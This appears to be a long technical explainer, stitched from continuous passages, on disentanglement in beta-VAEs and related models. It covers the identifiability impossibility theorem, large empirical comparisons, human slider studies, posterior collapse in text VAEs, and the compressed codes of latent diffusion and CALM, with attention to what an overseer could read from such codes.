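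The results for equal variances were also as expected. Rolínek and colleagues embedded a flat square in three dimensions and trained linear beta-VAEs to recover its two sides. When the sides were equally long, the codes came out at a different angle each time, with an average score of 0.51. The average rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long.

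The directions of high variance may not exactly match the factors a person would name. If two factors change many of the same pixels, their effects are usually not at right angles, and a linear VAE's latents will mix them. Variance also doesn't explain why models of the simple shapes separated horizontal from vertical position, because Burgess and colleagues found that these two factors took equal shares of a small information budget, so neither stands out.

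Independence may break this tie. If dots are spread evenly over a square whose sides run along the axes, a dot's horizontal position reveals nothing about its vertical position. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the two coordinates depend on each other, because a dot at the far left must be at middle height. A nonlinear model that favours independent latents could therefore prefer the original axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) concludes that disentanglement relies on both independence and right-angled effects, and that neither is unique to VAEs. But two independent factors with normal distributions and equal variance stay independent at every angle, so independence can't break the tie between them. A more general impossibility theorem extends the problem beyond rotations.

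### What beta adds

If the shape of the noise aligns the latents, beta's own role is less obvious. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that, with a normal prior and encoder, training with a given beta is equivalent to training an ordinary VAE with an extra reward for noise. Apart from a rescaling of the latents, the loss becomes

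loss = ordinary VAE loss − (beta − 1) × (sum of ln σ over the latents)

where σ is the encoder's standard deviation for each latent. More noise makes the codes of different inputs overlap more. Mathieu and colleagues argue that beta mainly controls this overlap and does nothing directly to favour meaningful latents over a rotated version of them.

They acknowledge that beta has an indirect effect when the noise is diagonal. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, the penalty for a 45-degree rotation is 0.22 at a beta of 1 and 0.89 at a beta of 4, because the penalty scales with beta as long as the model still encodes both factors. A higher beta therefore strengthens an existing bias toward aligned latents, until it starts deleting the factors.

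Experiments disagree about how much this matters. On the simple shapes, Mathieu and colleagues saw no improvement in disentanglement from raising beta with the usual prior, though scores varied widely between training runs. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that, averaged over five runs on the same dataset, disentanglement broadly increased with beta when the noise was diagonal. Fil and colleagues had also found that a beta of 4 did better than a beta of 1. Most of this evidence suggests that the effect is real but small compared with the random variation between runs.

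Mathieu and colleagues got better results by changing the prior. They gave the latents priors with different variances, so that rotating the code changed the loss. This improved disentanglement at the same reconstruction quality, and letting the model learn the variances improved disentanglement further. They see the prior as the way to specify the structure a user wants, and accept that this choice is subjective.

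### Penalising dependence instead of information

Beta penalises both parts of the rate, the mutual information and the mismatch with the prior, but only some of the mismatch measures dependence between latents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the mismatch again:

rate = mutual information + total correlation + dimension-wise KL

Total correlation is the KL divergence from the overall distribution of codes to the product of the latents' individual distributions, so it is zero when the latents are independent. Two normally distributed latents with a correlation of 0.9 have a total correlation of 0.83 nats. The dimension-wise KL is the sum of the KL divergences from each latent's own distribution to its prior. The split is exact whenever the prior treats the latents as independent, and the proof only adds and subtracts the logarithms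 of two distributions inside the KL divergence.

Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty on total correlation explains the success of the beta-VAE. Their alternative, the beta-TCVAE, applies beta to that part alone:

loss = distortion + mutual information + beta × total correlation + dimension-wise KL

At the optimum of the linear example, the latents are independent and each matches its prior exactly, so the entire rate of 3.45 nats is mutual information. Raising beta from 1 to 4 in a beta-VAE therefore removes 1.84 nats of information without making the latents any more independent. A beta-TCVAE keeps all 3.45 nats and an error of 0.30 at any beta above 1. It still loses factors with a variance below 0.1, because the weight on mutual information is still 1.

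Total correlation is hard to measure during training because it depends on the codes of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of training examples, using weights to correct for the data outside the batch. Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent loss, called FactorVAE. To estimate total correlation, they shuffle each latent's values between pictures, which removes any dependence between latents, and train a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. The better it does this, the more dependent the latents are. Their estimates were consistently too low, but a heavier penalty still reduced the true total correlation.

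On the simple shapes, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's score, compared with 0.73 for the best beta-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Neither reliably captured which shape was in the picture. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the beta-TCVAE's typical score was also higher than the beta-VAE's, but about half its runs could still do poorly.

The result most relevant to an overseer came from images of chairs. Besides the properties the beta-VAE found, the beta-TCVAE found two subtler ones, the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs. Chen and colleagues think these need more information about the input than the beta-VAE retains, which fits the linear calculation. However, the evidence comes from traversals, which again need interpretation. Among the 15 attributes they list for celebrity photographs, "mustache" and "glasses" are two ends of the same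 latent, as are "smile" and "shadow".

Low total correlation does not guarantee a readable code either. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is zero if all latents but one have collapsed. It is also a questionable target when the underlying factors are correlated, as they often are outside artificial datasets. Chen and colleagues tested this with computer-generated faces that varied only in pose, making some combinations of angles up to four times as common as others. The beta-TCVAE still did better than the beta-VAE, but uneven sampling made a disentangled model less likely overall.

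## Twelve thousand models and tests with people

Independence can't identify the right rotation of a code whose latents have equal normal distributions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the same problem affects independent latents with any continuous distribution, because a flexible decoder can undo curved mixtures as well as rotations. They then trained more than 12,000 VAEs to see how well the standard methods separate factors in practice.

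### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the data come from d independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d at least 2, so their joint density is the product p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f meet two conditions:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The remixed code f(z) therefore fits the prior as well as the original does, but changing any one factor changes every number in it. The proof constructs f in four steps:

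1. Replace each factor with its quantile, which is the share of cases with a lower value. Call this g. The results are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each quantile with the value at that quantile of a standard normal distribution. Call this h.
3. Multiply by a matrix A that rotates or reflects the code and has no zero entries, so every number mixes with every other. Independent standard normal values stay independent and standard normal.
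4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

In symbols, f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))).

Suppose dots are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and step 3 is a 45-degree rotation. A dot at (0.5, 0.5) keeps the code (0.5, 0.5), while a dot at (0.9, 0.5) gets the code (0.82, 0.82). The dots differ only in horizontal position, but their codes differ in both numbers. Across all the dots, the two numbers are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Requiring independence therefore rules out an ordinary rotation of the square, but not this curved mixture.

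A decoder can undo f before it draws the picture. The original and remixed models then produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no method can identify the true code from pictures alone, however many it uses.

The theorem covers priors that treat the latents as independent, and Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, points out that the theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. A method can succeed if it favours some codes over others and the factors in the dataset happen to match that preference. In a VAE, the independent noise in each latent creates a preference for the directions of greatest variance.

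Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much VAEs depend on this match. They slightly altered every image in two standard datasets so that the directions of greatest local variance no longer lined up with the factors, but left the factors themselves unchanged. Disentanglement fell drastically for the leading VAE-based methods, but not for a method that learns from the order of images in time. The good results on the original datasets therefore depended on this alignment, and there is no reason to assume that a new dataset will have it.

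### Luck, method and strength

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: the beta-VAE, a version of it whose information budget rises during training, FactorVAE, the beta-TCVAE, and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latents directly. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed controls the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. All the models had ten latents and the same network design. The datasets were the simple black-and-white shapes, three harder versions of them (coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, and backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*), and one collection each of cars, toys and rendered 3D scenes.

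They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement and calculated how much of the variation in scores each choice explained. On average, the method explained 37%, and the method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best, although some might have done better at strengths other than the six the team had fixed in advance.

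This means that comparing one beta-VAE trained with a beta of 1 to another trained with a beta of 4 is weak evidence about the effect of beta. It also makes small differences between methods hard to trust when they come from a few runs.

Making the penalty stronger didn't reliably help either, and no rule for setting its strength worked across datasets. Researchers usually read the encoder's mean, without the noise that training adds. As the penalty grew, the noisy codes generally became less dependent on each other, but the means became more dependent, except in the form of DIP-VAE that penalises correlations between the means.

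For example, suppose the means of two latents each have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each. The noisy values then have a correlation of only 0.18. If everything is normally distributed, their total correlation is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means. The latents would look nearly independent in a training log, even though an observer reading the means would find them largely redundant.

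### Choosing a model without labels

Training many models and keeping the best one would reduce the role of luck, but all six disentanglement scores need the true factors, which an unlabelled dataset doesn't include. Locatello and colleagues checked whether anything available without labels could replace these scores. None of the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full loss or the estimated total correlation consistently tracked disentanglement.

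They also tried choosing the method and strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them elsewhere. The table shows how often a model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model.

| Where the chosen settings were used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

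Picking at random would succeed about half the time, so little of the benefit carries over to a new dataset. The scores also disagree somewhat. Five of the six were correlated, but the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset. Zietlow and colleagues note that Duan and colleagues have since used the link between VAEs and PCA to develop a way to select models, so the problem may be less hopeless than it looked in 2018.

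The team also tested the claim that a classifier needs fewer labelled examples to learn from disentangled codes. They measured this by dividing a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with a higher ratio. The team did not test whether people could interpret the codes, but suggested interpretability as a promising place to look for practical benefits.

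### Ways around the theorem

Researchers have responded to the theorem by adding either an assumption about the data or extra information. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes local isometry, which means that a small change in the factors moves the image an equal distance in pixel space. In symbols, JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the factors.

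This rules out the curved mixtures in the proof because they stretch distances. In the square, the two dots are 0.4 apart but their remixed codes are 0.45 apart, and the stretching varies from place to place. Only rotations, reflections and shifts remain. ICA can then find the right rotation if the factors are far enough from normally distributed. The proof also holds if each factor has its own scale, such as a logarithmic one.

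Horan and colleagues tested a method that applies PCA to small neighbourhoods of similar images, joins the results into one map and then runs ICA. They used eight sets of realistic images from an image generator, each with two varying factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. The method recovered both factors in every set, while the autoencoders they compared it with, including a beta-VAE, did no better than PCA. In one set of cat images, the method's code had a correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The comparison is a little unfair to the beta-VAE, because Horan and colleagues took its beta from another paper instead of tuning it.

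The method also needs images that densely cover the possible combinations of factor values. Each set had 3,000 images for two factors, so covering ten equally densely would take 3,000⁵ images, or more than 10¹⁷. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can mislead this type of method and that running it on millions of images is difficult.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* requires the factors' effects to be at right angles to each other, but doesn't require equal distances. It proves that the true code is recoverable for independent factors if at most one of them is normally distributed. The proof also covers dependent factors, as long as every combination of their values can occur. Both versions also require technical conditions on how the factors interact.

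The requirement that all combinations be possible matters because more than one pair of factors can have effects at right angles. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be described by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre, and both pairs have effects at right angles. But the ball can be further from the centre in some directions than in others, so some combinations of distance and angle are impossible. Of the two pairs, only the coordinates along the sides meet the theorem's requirement.

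*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also gives conditions for recovering the factors that don't depend on their statistics. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) allows almost any smooth, invertible relation between factors and data, but it recovers only a coarse version of each factor and requires sudden jumps in how common that factor's values are. None of these results contradicts the impossibility theorem, because each adds an assumption that the theorem doesn't make. It is hard for an overseer to know whether that assumption holds for the factors they care about.

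Extra information can replace some of these assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues developed an identifiable VAE, in which the prior depends on another observed variable, such as the time of a recording. Because the distribution of the factors changes with that variable, a remixed code that fits one moment may not fit another. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) found that extra information can largely separate the factors even when it has far fewer dimensions than the code.

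Pairs of images can also provide this information. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm differ in some factors and share the rest. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, it is enough to know how many factors changed in each pair, without knowing which. Their practical method doesn't need the number either:

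1. Encode both images and compute, for each latent, the KL divergence between the two encodings.
2. Treat latents with a small divergence as unchanged. The cutoff is halfway between the smallest and largest divergence.
3. Average the two encodings of each unchanged latent, so that both images have to share it.
4. Train with the usual beta-VAE loss on both images.

They trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, one of them made up of real images of a robot. The method learned disentangled codes reliably, and they could choose good models without labels for the factors. The method assumes that some factors stay the same in each pair. The problem is still harder for single, unlabelled observations, and *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls recovering causally related factors from them an open challenge.

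### Rebuilding pictures with sliders

The scores in all these studies compare latents with known factors. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people could use the latents. Participants saw a starting picture and a target, both decoded from codes. Each latent of the starting picture had a slider, and the picture changed as the participant moved it. Participants had to reach 90% agreement with the target for most data, or 75% for handwritten digits, and could skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds of trying.

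Two of the datasets had known factors. One was the simple shapes, and the other was graphs that add a straight line to a wave, with five factors such as slope and frequency. For each of these datasets, 15 people recruited online did the task with all three models: a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, and a decoder controlled by the true factors. For digits, which have no complete list of factors, a different group of 15 people tried each model. The digit models included InfoGAN and a beta-TCVAE with a weight of 10 on total correlation. A semi-supervised version of the beta-TCVAE also received the digit's label during training, so one of its controls chose the digit.

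The table shows results for models with five latents (the semi-supervised model also has the digit control). The disentanglement score is 1 if each latent helps to predict only one factor. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard).

| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
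| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Graphs | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Graphs | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Graphs | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | Beta-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | Semi-supervised beta-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On both datasets with known factors, people solved more questions with models that had higher disentanglement scores. This is encouraging, but it rests on three models per dataset, and the score leaves out a lot. The shapes VAE and the graphs VAE both scored 0.40, yet people found the shapes VAE nearly as hard as the plain autoencoder and the graphs VAE about as easy as the true factors. In a smaller study where participants thought aloud, one person was confused that two latents of the shapes VAE moved the object diagonally.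 Someone using the graphs VAE quickly found separate controls for slope and height.

On digits, the ordinary VAE hardly improved on the autoencoder. The beta-TCVAE did better, but its advantage is uncertain because each model had only 15 participants, whose results varied widely. The gap between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model is much clearer. The true gap may be larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven digit questions, which probably removed more people from the harder models.

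Ten computer science students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, and could type a name next to each slider. Five of them used models with five latents. Only one of these students named any of the autoencoder's latents, while all five named at least one in each version of the beta-TCVAE. But the students often disagreed about what the unsupervised version's latents did. Their names for one latent were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". They agreed more closely on names for the semi-supervised version.

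People might also solve more questions with a model simply because it can draw fewer different pictures. The beta-TCVAE reconstructed digits less accurately than the autoencoder, so random slider movements could have come close to the target more often. Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model reconstructed digits better than the unsupervised beta-TCVAE and was still easier to use. On the graphs, the true factors lost no detail and gave the best results. Participants also said they planned their moves when they understood the sliders and tried sliders one by one when they didn't.

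The same decoder produced both the starting picture and the target, which limits what the task can show about oversight. If a model had dropped a detail from its code, the detail was missing from both pictures, and no participant could notice the loss. The task measures how well people can control what remains in the code, so a model could do well even if a high penalty had deleted something important.

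### Why looking at one latent at a time can mislead

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a simpler one, in which participants saw a picture and guessed whether one of its latents was low, medium or high. The screen also showed either traversals of that latent or example pictures for each level. The simpler task resembles the way researchers usually inspect a beta-VAE, but it didn't clearly separate good models from bad ones. When participants saw example pictures of the graphs, they answered 81% of questions correctly for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors.

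The interviews suggest this happened because participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent meant. The autoencoder's examples sometimes looked so alike within each level that matching was trivial. Some true factors were hard to judge by eye. For example, a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks like one that hasn't moved. People were about equally confident whichever model they used. For the graphs, their average agreement that the latent made sense was 3.73 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the true factors.

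When the number of latents in the slider task rose from five to ten, participants' agreement that they understood many of the semi-supervised model's latents fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. The online participants still solved almost as many questions. Ross and colleagues suspect that 100 latents would overload a person's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time.

### What beta does reliably

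The slider study supports the idea that disentangled codes are easier to use. But it doesn't show how much of that benefit beta can provide, because none of its models was a beta-VAE with a beta above 1 and it didn't vary the strength of any penalty.

*Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection* (Rossi, 2025) shows beta's own effect more clearly, though it involved no test with users. Rossi trained beta-VAEs on a year of transactions from accounts at a Dutch bank. With 50 latents and a beta of 1, the five most informative latents accounted for 13% of the total KL. The top five accounted for 67% at a beta of 1,000 and 96% at a beta of 10,000, when only two latents were still active.

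Rossi then compared the latents with 16 known quantities, such as an account's average balance and its salary and tax payments. As beta rose, each quantity became concentrated in fewer latents and each latent became slightly more specialised, but both trends reversed at very high values. The best beta depended on the number of latents, and finding it required the known quantities. The comparison left out quantities that were zero for more than 90% of accounts, including cryptocurrency payments, so it can't show whether the code kept some of the rare behaviour that an investigator might most want to see.

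Raising beta in a small VAE reliably reduces the total KL and, when beta is high enough, leaves fewer active latents to examine. Anyone inspecting the model can check this without labels by measuring the KL of each latent. The remaining latents may still not correspond to factors a person would recognise, because that also depends on the dataset and the random seed. It is therefore safer to train several models and to test any names for the latents on cases where the answer is known. If labels or related pairs of images are available, training with them is likely to help more than tuning beta further.

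## Text VAEs and the compressed codes inside large generators

In most of the image models discussed so far, the decoder's only information about the image came from the code. A text decoder usually has a second source, because it also predicts each word from the words before it. If those words are enough, the decoder doesn't need the code.

### How a text decoder comes to ignore its code

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues adapted the VAE to sentences. They wanted a single code to capture properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style. Their encoder and decoder were recurrent networks, which process one word at a time. During training, the decoder predicted each word from the code and the true preceding words.

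Straightforward training almost always failed because, with most settings, every latent collapsed to the prior. The decoder still worked as an ordinary language model, so its text stayed fluent.

One reason is that the probability of a sentence is exactly the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the earlier ones. A flexible enough decoder can therefore reach the lowest possible total loss with a rate of zero. The image decoders in early VAEs could not do this because they predicted each pixel independently given the code, so any dependence between pixels had to come from the code.

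The other reason is the order in which the model learns. Early in training, random noise in the code disturbs the decoder's predictions, while simple patterns from one word to the next are easy to learn, so the decoder learns those patterns and stops responding to the code. The encoder then gets almost no signal about how to reduce distortion, but the KL penalty still pulls it towards the prior. This state is stable, so more training doesn't help.

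In the linear VAE, a latent collapses when its factor varies too little for the gain in reconstruction to outweigh the penalty. A text VAE's code can lose even a major property of the sentence if the decoder can predict that property from the first few words.

### Warm-up, word dropout and free bits

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. The first, KL warm-up, starts beta at 0 and gradually raises it to 1, so the encoder can store information before the KL penalty reaches full strength. The KL typically rose sharply early in training, fell sharply as the penalty grew, and then slowly rose again. Because the final loss is the same as an ordinary VAE's, the best solutions stay the same, and warm-up changes only which solution training finds.

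The second remedy, word dropout, weakens the decoder by replacing a random share of the preceding words with a placeholder during training. This makes the code more useful. In the extreme case, the decoder gets none of the preceding words. The table gives test results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, in nats per sentence.

| Decoder sees | Model | Rate | Distortion | Total loss |
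|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding words | Language model without a code | – | 100 | 100 |
| Preceding words | VAE | 2 | 99 | 101 |
| No words | Language model without a code | – | 135 | 135 |
| No words | VAE | 15 | 110 | 125 |

Bowman and colleagues considered only settings in which the code carried a non-trivial amount of information, yet the standard VAE still had a rate of just 2 nats. Its total loss was also slightly worse than the loss of the model without a code, so someone choosing between the two by total loss would pick the model that has no code to inspect.

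Word dropout made the decoder depend on the code, but too much of it made the sentences worse. In tests on a large collection of novels, the team drew random codes and decoded each one by always choosing the most likely next word. With no word dropout, the results were stock phrases of dialogue. When the decoder had kept 75% of the words in training, the sentences were varied and fluent. When it had seen none of the words, the code carried the most information, but the sentences were no longer plausible English.

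Even a code that hasn't collapsed may lack the information an overseer wants. These codes mostly captured syntax, such as the number of words and their parts of speech, and some information about topic. Two sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment could have similar codes, so an overseer could not rely on the code to tell a happy sentence from an unhappy one.

A third remedy, free bits, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2016, puts a floor under the penalty for each latent:

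penalty = beta × (sum over latents of the larger of λ and that latent's KL)

Once a latent's KL is below λ, reducing it further doesn't lower the loss, so each latent can carry up to λ nats without penalty.

More recent text VAEs use pretrained transformers. *Optimus*, described in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), uses the language models BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, and the code influences every layer of the decoder. A pretrained decoder is better at predicting words from context, so by Bowman and colleagues' argument the code should add even less.

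### Giving the decoder the wrong code

A direct way to test whether a decoder uses its code is to swap in the code of a different sentence. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, ran this test on a small text VAE with 16 latents and 6,000 training sentences. They first trained it with a beta of 0.01, then continued training from there in three ways: with the same beta, with a beta of 1, and with a beta of 1 plus free bits at 0.5 nats per latent.

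For the swap, they kept the preceding words fixed and measured how much the decoder's next-word predictions changed, using average KL divergence. They also estimated the mutual information between sentence and code on 256 test sentences.

| Setting | Information in the code (nats) | Effect of the swap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.01 | 5.545 | 2.087 |
| Beta 1 | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| Beta 1 with free bits | 3.934 | 0.599 |

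The first figure for information is at the estimate's upper limit, the 5.545 nats needed to pick out one of 256 sentences, so the true amount may be larger. At a beta of 1, the swap had about a hundredth of the effect it had at 0.01, so which sentence the code came from made almost no difference to the decoder. The reconstruction loss still fell overall in all three settings, so someone watching only that number would have thought training was going well.

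Free bits preserved 71% of the measured information but only 29% of the swap's effect. A code can therefore contain a lot of information that the decoder barely uses. An observer who measured only the information would overestimate how much the code affects the model's output.

Karlov and Kravatskiy also asked whether fluctuations in the reconstruction loss could reveal the collapse. They repeatedly raised beta from 0 to 1, which made the code lose and regain information 41 times across the test runs. With a budget of 12 extra checks, measuring the code at regular intervals caught 38 of these changes, while measuring it when a statistic of the loss curve moved caught 28. Using the loss curve worked better only with a budget of 6 checks, when it caught 18 changes and regular measurement caught 12. When regular measurements are practical, it is better to test the code itself than to rely on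 the loss curve.

### The KL weight in image generators

Some large generators contain a trained bottleneck. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) built one in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation diffusion models need. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, which is slow when every step processes every pixel. They first trained an autoencoder and then ran the diffusion model on its codes. In one version, the autoencoder turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into 4,096 latents.

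"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" tests two ways to regularise the code, one of which is a KL penalty with a weight of about 0.000001. The weight is this small to keep reconstructions faithful, and the penalty is only meant to stop the latents from taking on an arbitrary scale. It doesn't bring the codes close to the prior's scale, so the latents are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 before the diffusion model is trained.

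This weight is four million times smaller than a beta of 4, but the two models measure reconstruction error differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, in the linear VAE, the pressure on latents to line up with separate factors shrinks in proportion to beta, so at this weight there would be almost none.

Rombach and colleagues also had no need for such latents. They distinguished perceptual compression, which removes detail people can hardly see, from semantic compression, which captures what an image shows and how its parts fit together. They gave the first job to the autoencoder and the second to the diffusion model. Someone looking for concepts in the autoencoder's code would therefore be searching the part of the system they built to preserve appearance.

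### How the reconstruction loss changes the code

The autoencoder for latent diffusion measures distortion with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss as well as squared pixel error. The perceptual loss compares the features that a trained image network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. The adversarial loss penalises reconstructions that a second network can distinguish from real images. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues, 2026) studies how such losses affect the code.

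They first proved that these losses can lower the rate a code needs. The image network can magnify a difference between two images by at most a fixed factor, so images with nearly the same pixels have nearly the same features. But images with similar features can differ in many pixels. Once the two losses have comparable scales, a code that is good enough for squared error is also good enough for the perceptual loss, which may need only a lower rate. A similar argument covers the adversarial loss.

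The proof concerns the best possible codes, which training may not find. Strano and colleagues therefore trained VAEs at five values of beta from 0.1 to 5, gradually replacing squared error with a perceptual or adversarial loss while keeping the overall scale of the distortion term fixed. The rate fell steadily as the share of the new loss grew, in every combination of network, dataset and loss they tried. Two models with the same beta can therefore store different amounts of information, even if their distortion terms have the same scale.

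Strano and colleagues then held the rate fixed, at four targets between 20 and 140, by adjusting beta during training. With squared error, the encoder gave a few latents precise values and left the others noisy, while the newer losses spread precision more evenly. They explain this by noting that a few directions account for most of the pixel variance in natural images. Squared error makes the encoder use its nats to encode those directions, while a perceptual loss is insensitive to many differences between pixels.

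More even precision could make individual latents harder to interpret. In the linear VAE, rotating the code raised the loss only when precision was unequal. If this carries over to deep networks, perceptual and adversarial losses weaken one of the main reasons for latents to match separate factors. Strano and colleagues did not test this, since they measured the shape of the noise and not how interpretable the latents were.

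These losses also make reconstructions less useful for checking what the code contains. Rombach and colleagues chose the adversarial loss partly because it prevents blur, but blur can show that the code has lost detail. A decoder trained to produce realistic images can invent plausible detail that the code lacks, so a sharp picture is weaker evidence that the detail was in the code.

### Codes for chunks of text

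*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM, a text generator with a similar bottleneck. An autoencoder compresses each chunk of four tokens into one vector, a transformer predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, and the decoder turns the predicted vector back into four tokens. CALM therefore needs a quarter as many generation steps.

A plain autoencoder with only ten latents recovered over 99.9% of tokens, but a tiny change to its code vector could decode to completely unrelated text. This was a problem because the transformer's predictions always contain small errors. To get a smoother code, the team used a VAE with 128 latents and a beta of 0.001. They also applied free bits at 0.5 nats per latent, and during training they randomly dropped 15% of the latents and masked 15% of the input tokens.

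They compared autoencoders by training the same transformer on each one's codes and scoring the text it produced (higher is better).

| Autoencoder | Score |
|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 3.99 |
| KL penalty | 3.48 |
| KL penalty with free bits | 4.13 |
| KL penalty with free bits, dropped latents and masked tokens | 4.70 |

The KL penalty alone made the results worse because 71 of the 128 latents collapsed into pure noise, which disrupted the transformer's training. Free bits solved that problem. When the team varied beta, a small value helped, but at 0.1 the share of tokens recovered fell to about 99% and the score dropped sharply. They chose 0.001 because it suited the generator, without considering legibility.

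The finished code is close to the opposite of a disentangled one, because Shao and colleagues deliberately made it redundant so that it would survive errors. The encoder's standard deviations settle at about 0.3. By the formula for one latent, each latent therefore adds at least 0.75 nats to the rate, and all 128 add at least about 96 nats. Shao and colleagues estimate that a token carries at most about 18 bits, so four tokens carry at most about 50 nats. By this rough calculation, at least 46 nats of the rate must come from overlap between latents or from mismatch with the prior.

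An overseer can still read a CALM code by running the decoder, which returns the four tokens almost perfectly. But this only reveals text the model is about to output anyway. The autoencoder processes each chunk without its context, so the code contains nothing about why the model chose those words. Any evidence of that is in the transformer's activations, outside the bottleneck.

Reading the code without the full decoder is less dependable. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested how well simple readouts can replace the decoders of several text generators. For ELF, which keeps a separate vector for each token, a linear readout matched 97% of the decoder's choices. For CALM, a readout performed very differently on codes supplied to the decoder than on codes the model generated itself, at least with the amount of fitting they tried. An overseer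 would need a readout that works on the generated codes, so testing it only on encoded text could be misleading.

Codes like these will matter more to overseers if models use them for reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that reasons in vectors instead of written steps. The model learns to produce the codes of a text VAE, which was trained with a beta of 0.01 and represents each text as 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers. The reasoning model doesn't use the VAE's decoder during training or afterwards. An overseer could try to decode the model's vectors into text with it, but nothing in the reasoning model's training ensures that the text would accurately describe its reasoning.

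## Transformers, which have no KL term to tune

Most language models have no trained bottleneck. They consist of transformer layers, each with two parts. Attention copies information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running vector that carries information from layer to layer. The neurons that researchers try to interpret are the intermediate numbers in the MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires.

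### Where the beta-VAE argument breaks down

In a beta-VAE, the penalty on information and the independent noise in each latent encourage the model to put separate factors in separate latents. The decoder lets an observer see what each latent does. An ordinary language model has none of these mechanisms.

A transformer language model's training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. An activation can lose details that don't help with prediction, but nothing forces it to. Unlike a useless latent in a VAE, which returns to the prior, a useless coordinate of an activation has no default state to return to. Many training runs include a small penalty on large weights, but that penalty doesn't apply to the information in an activation.

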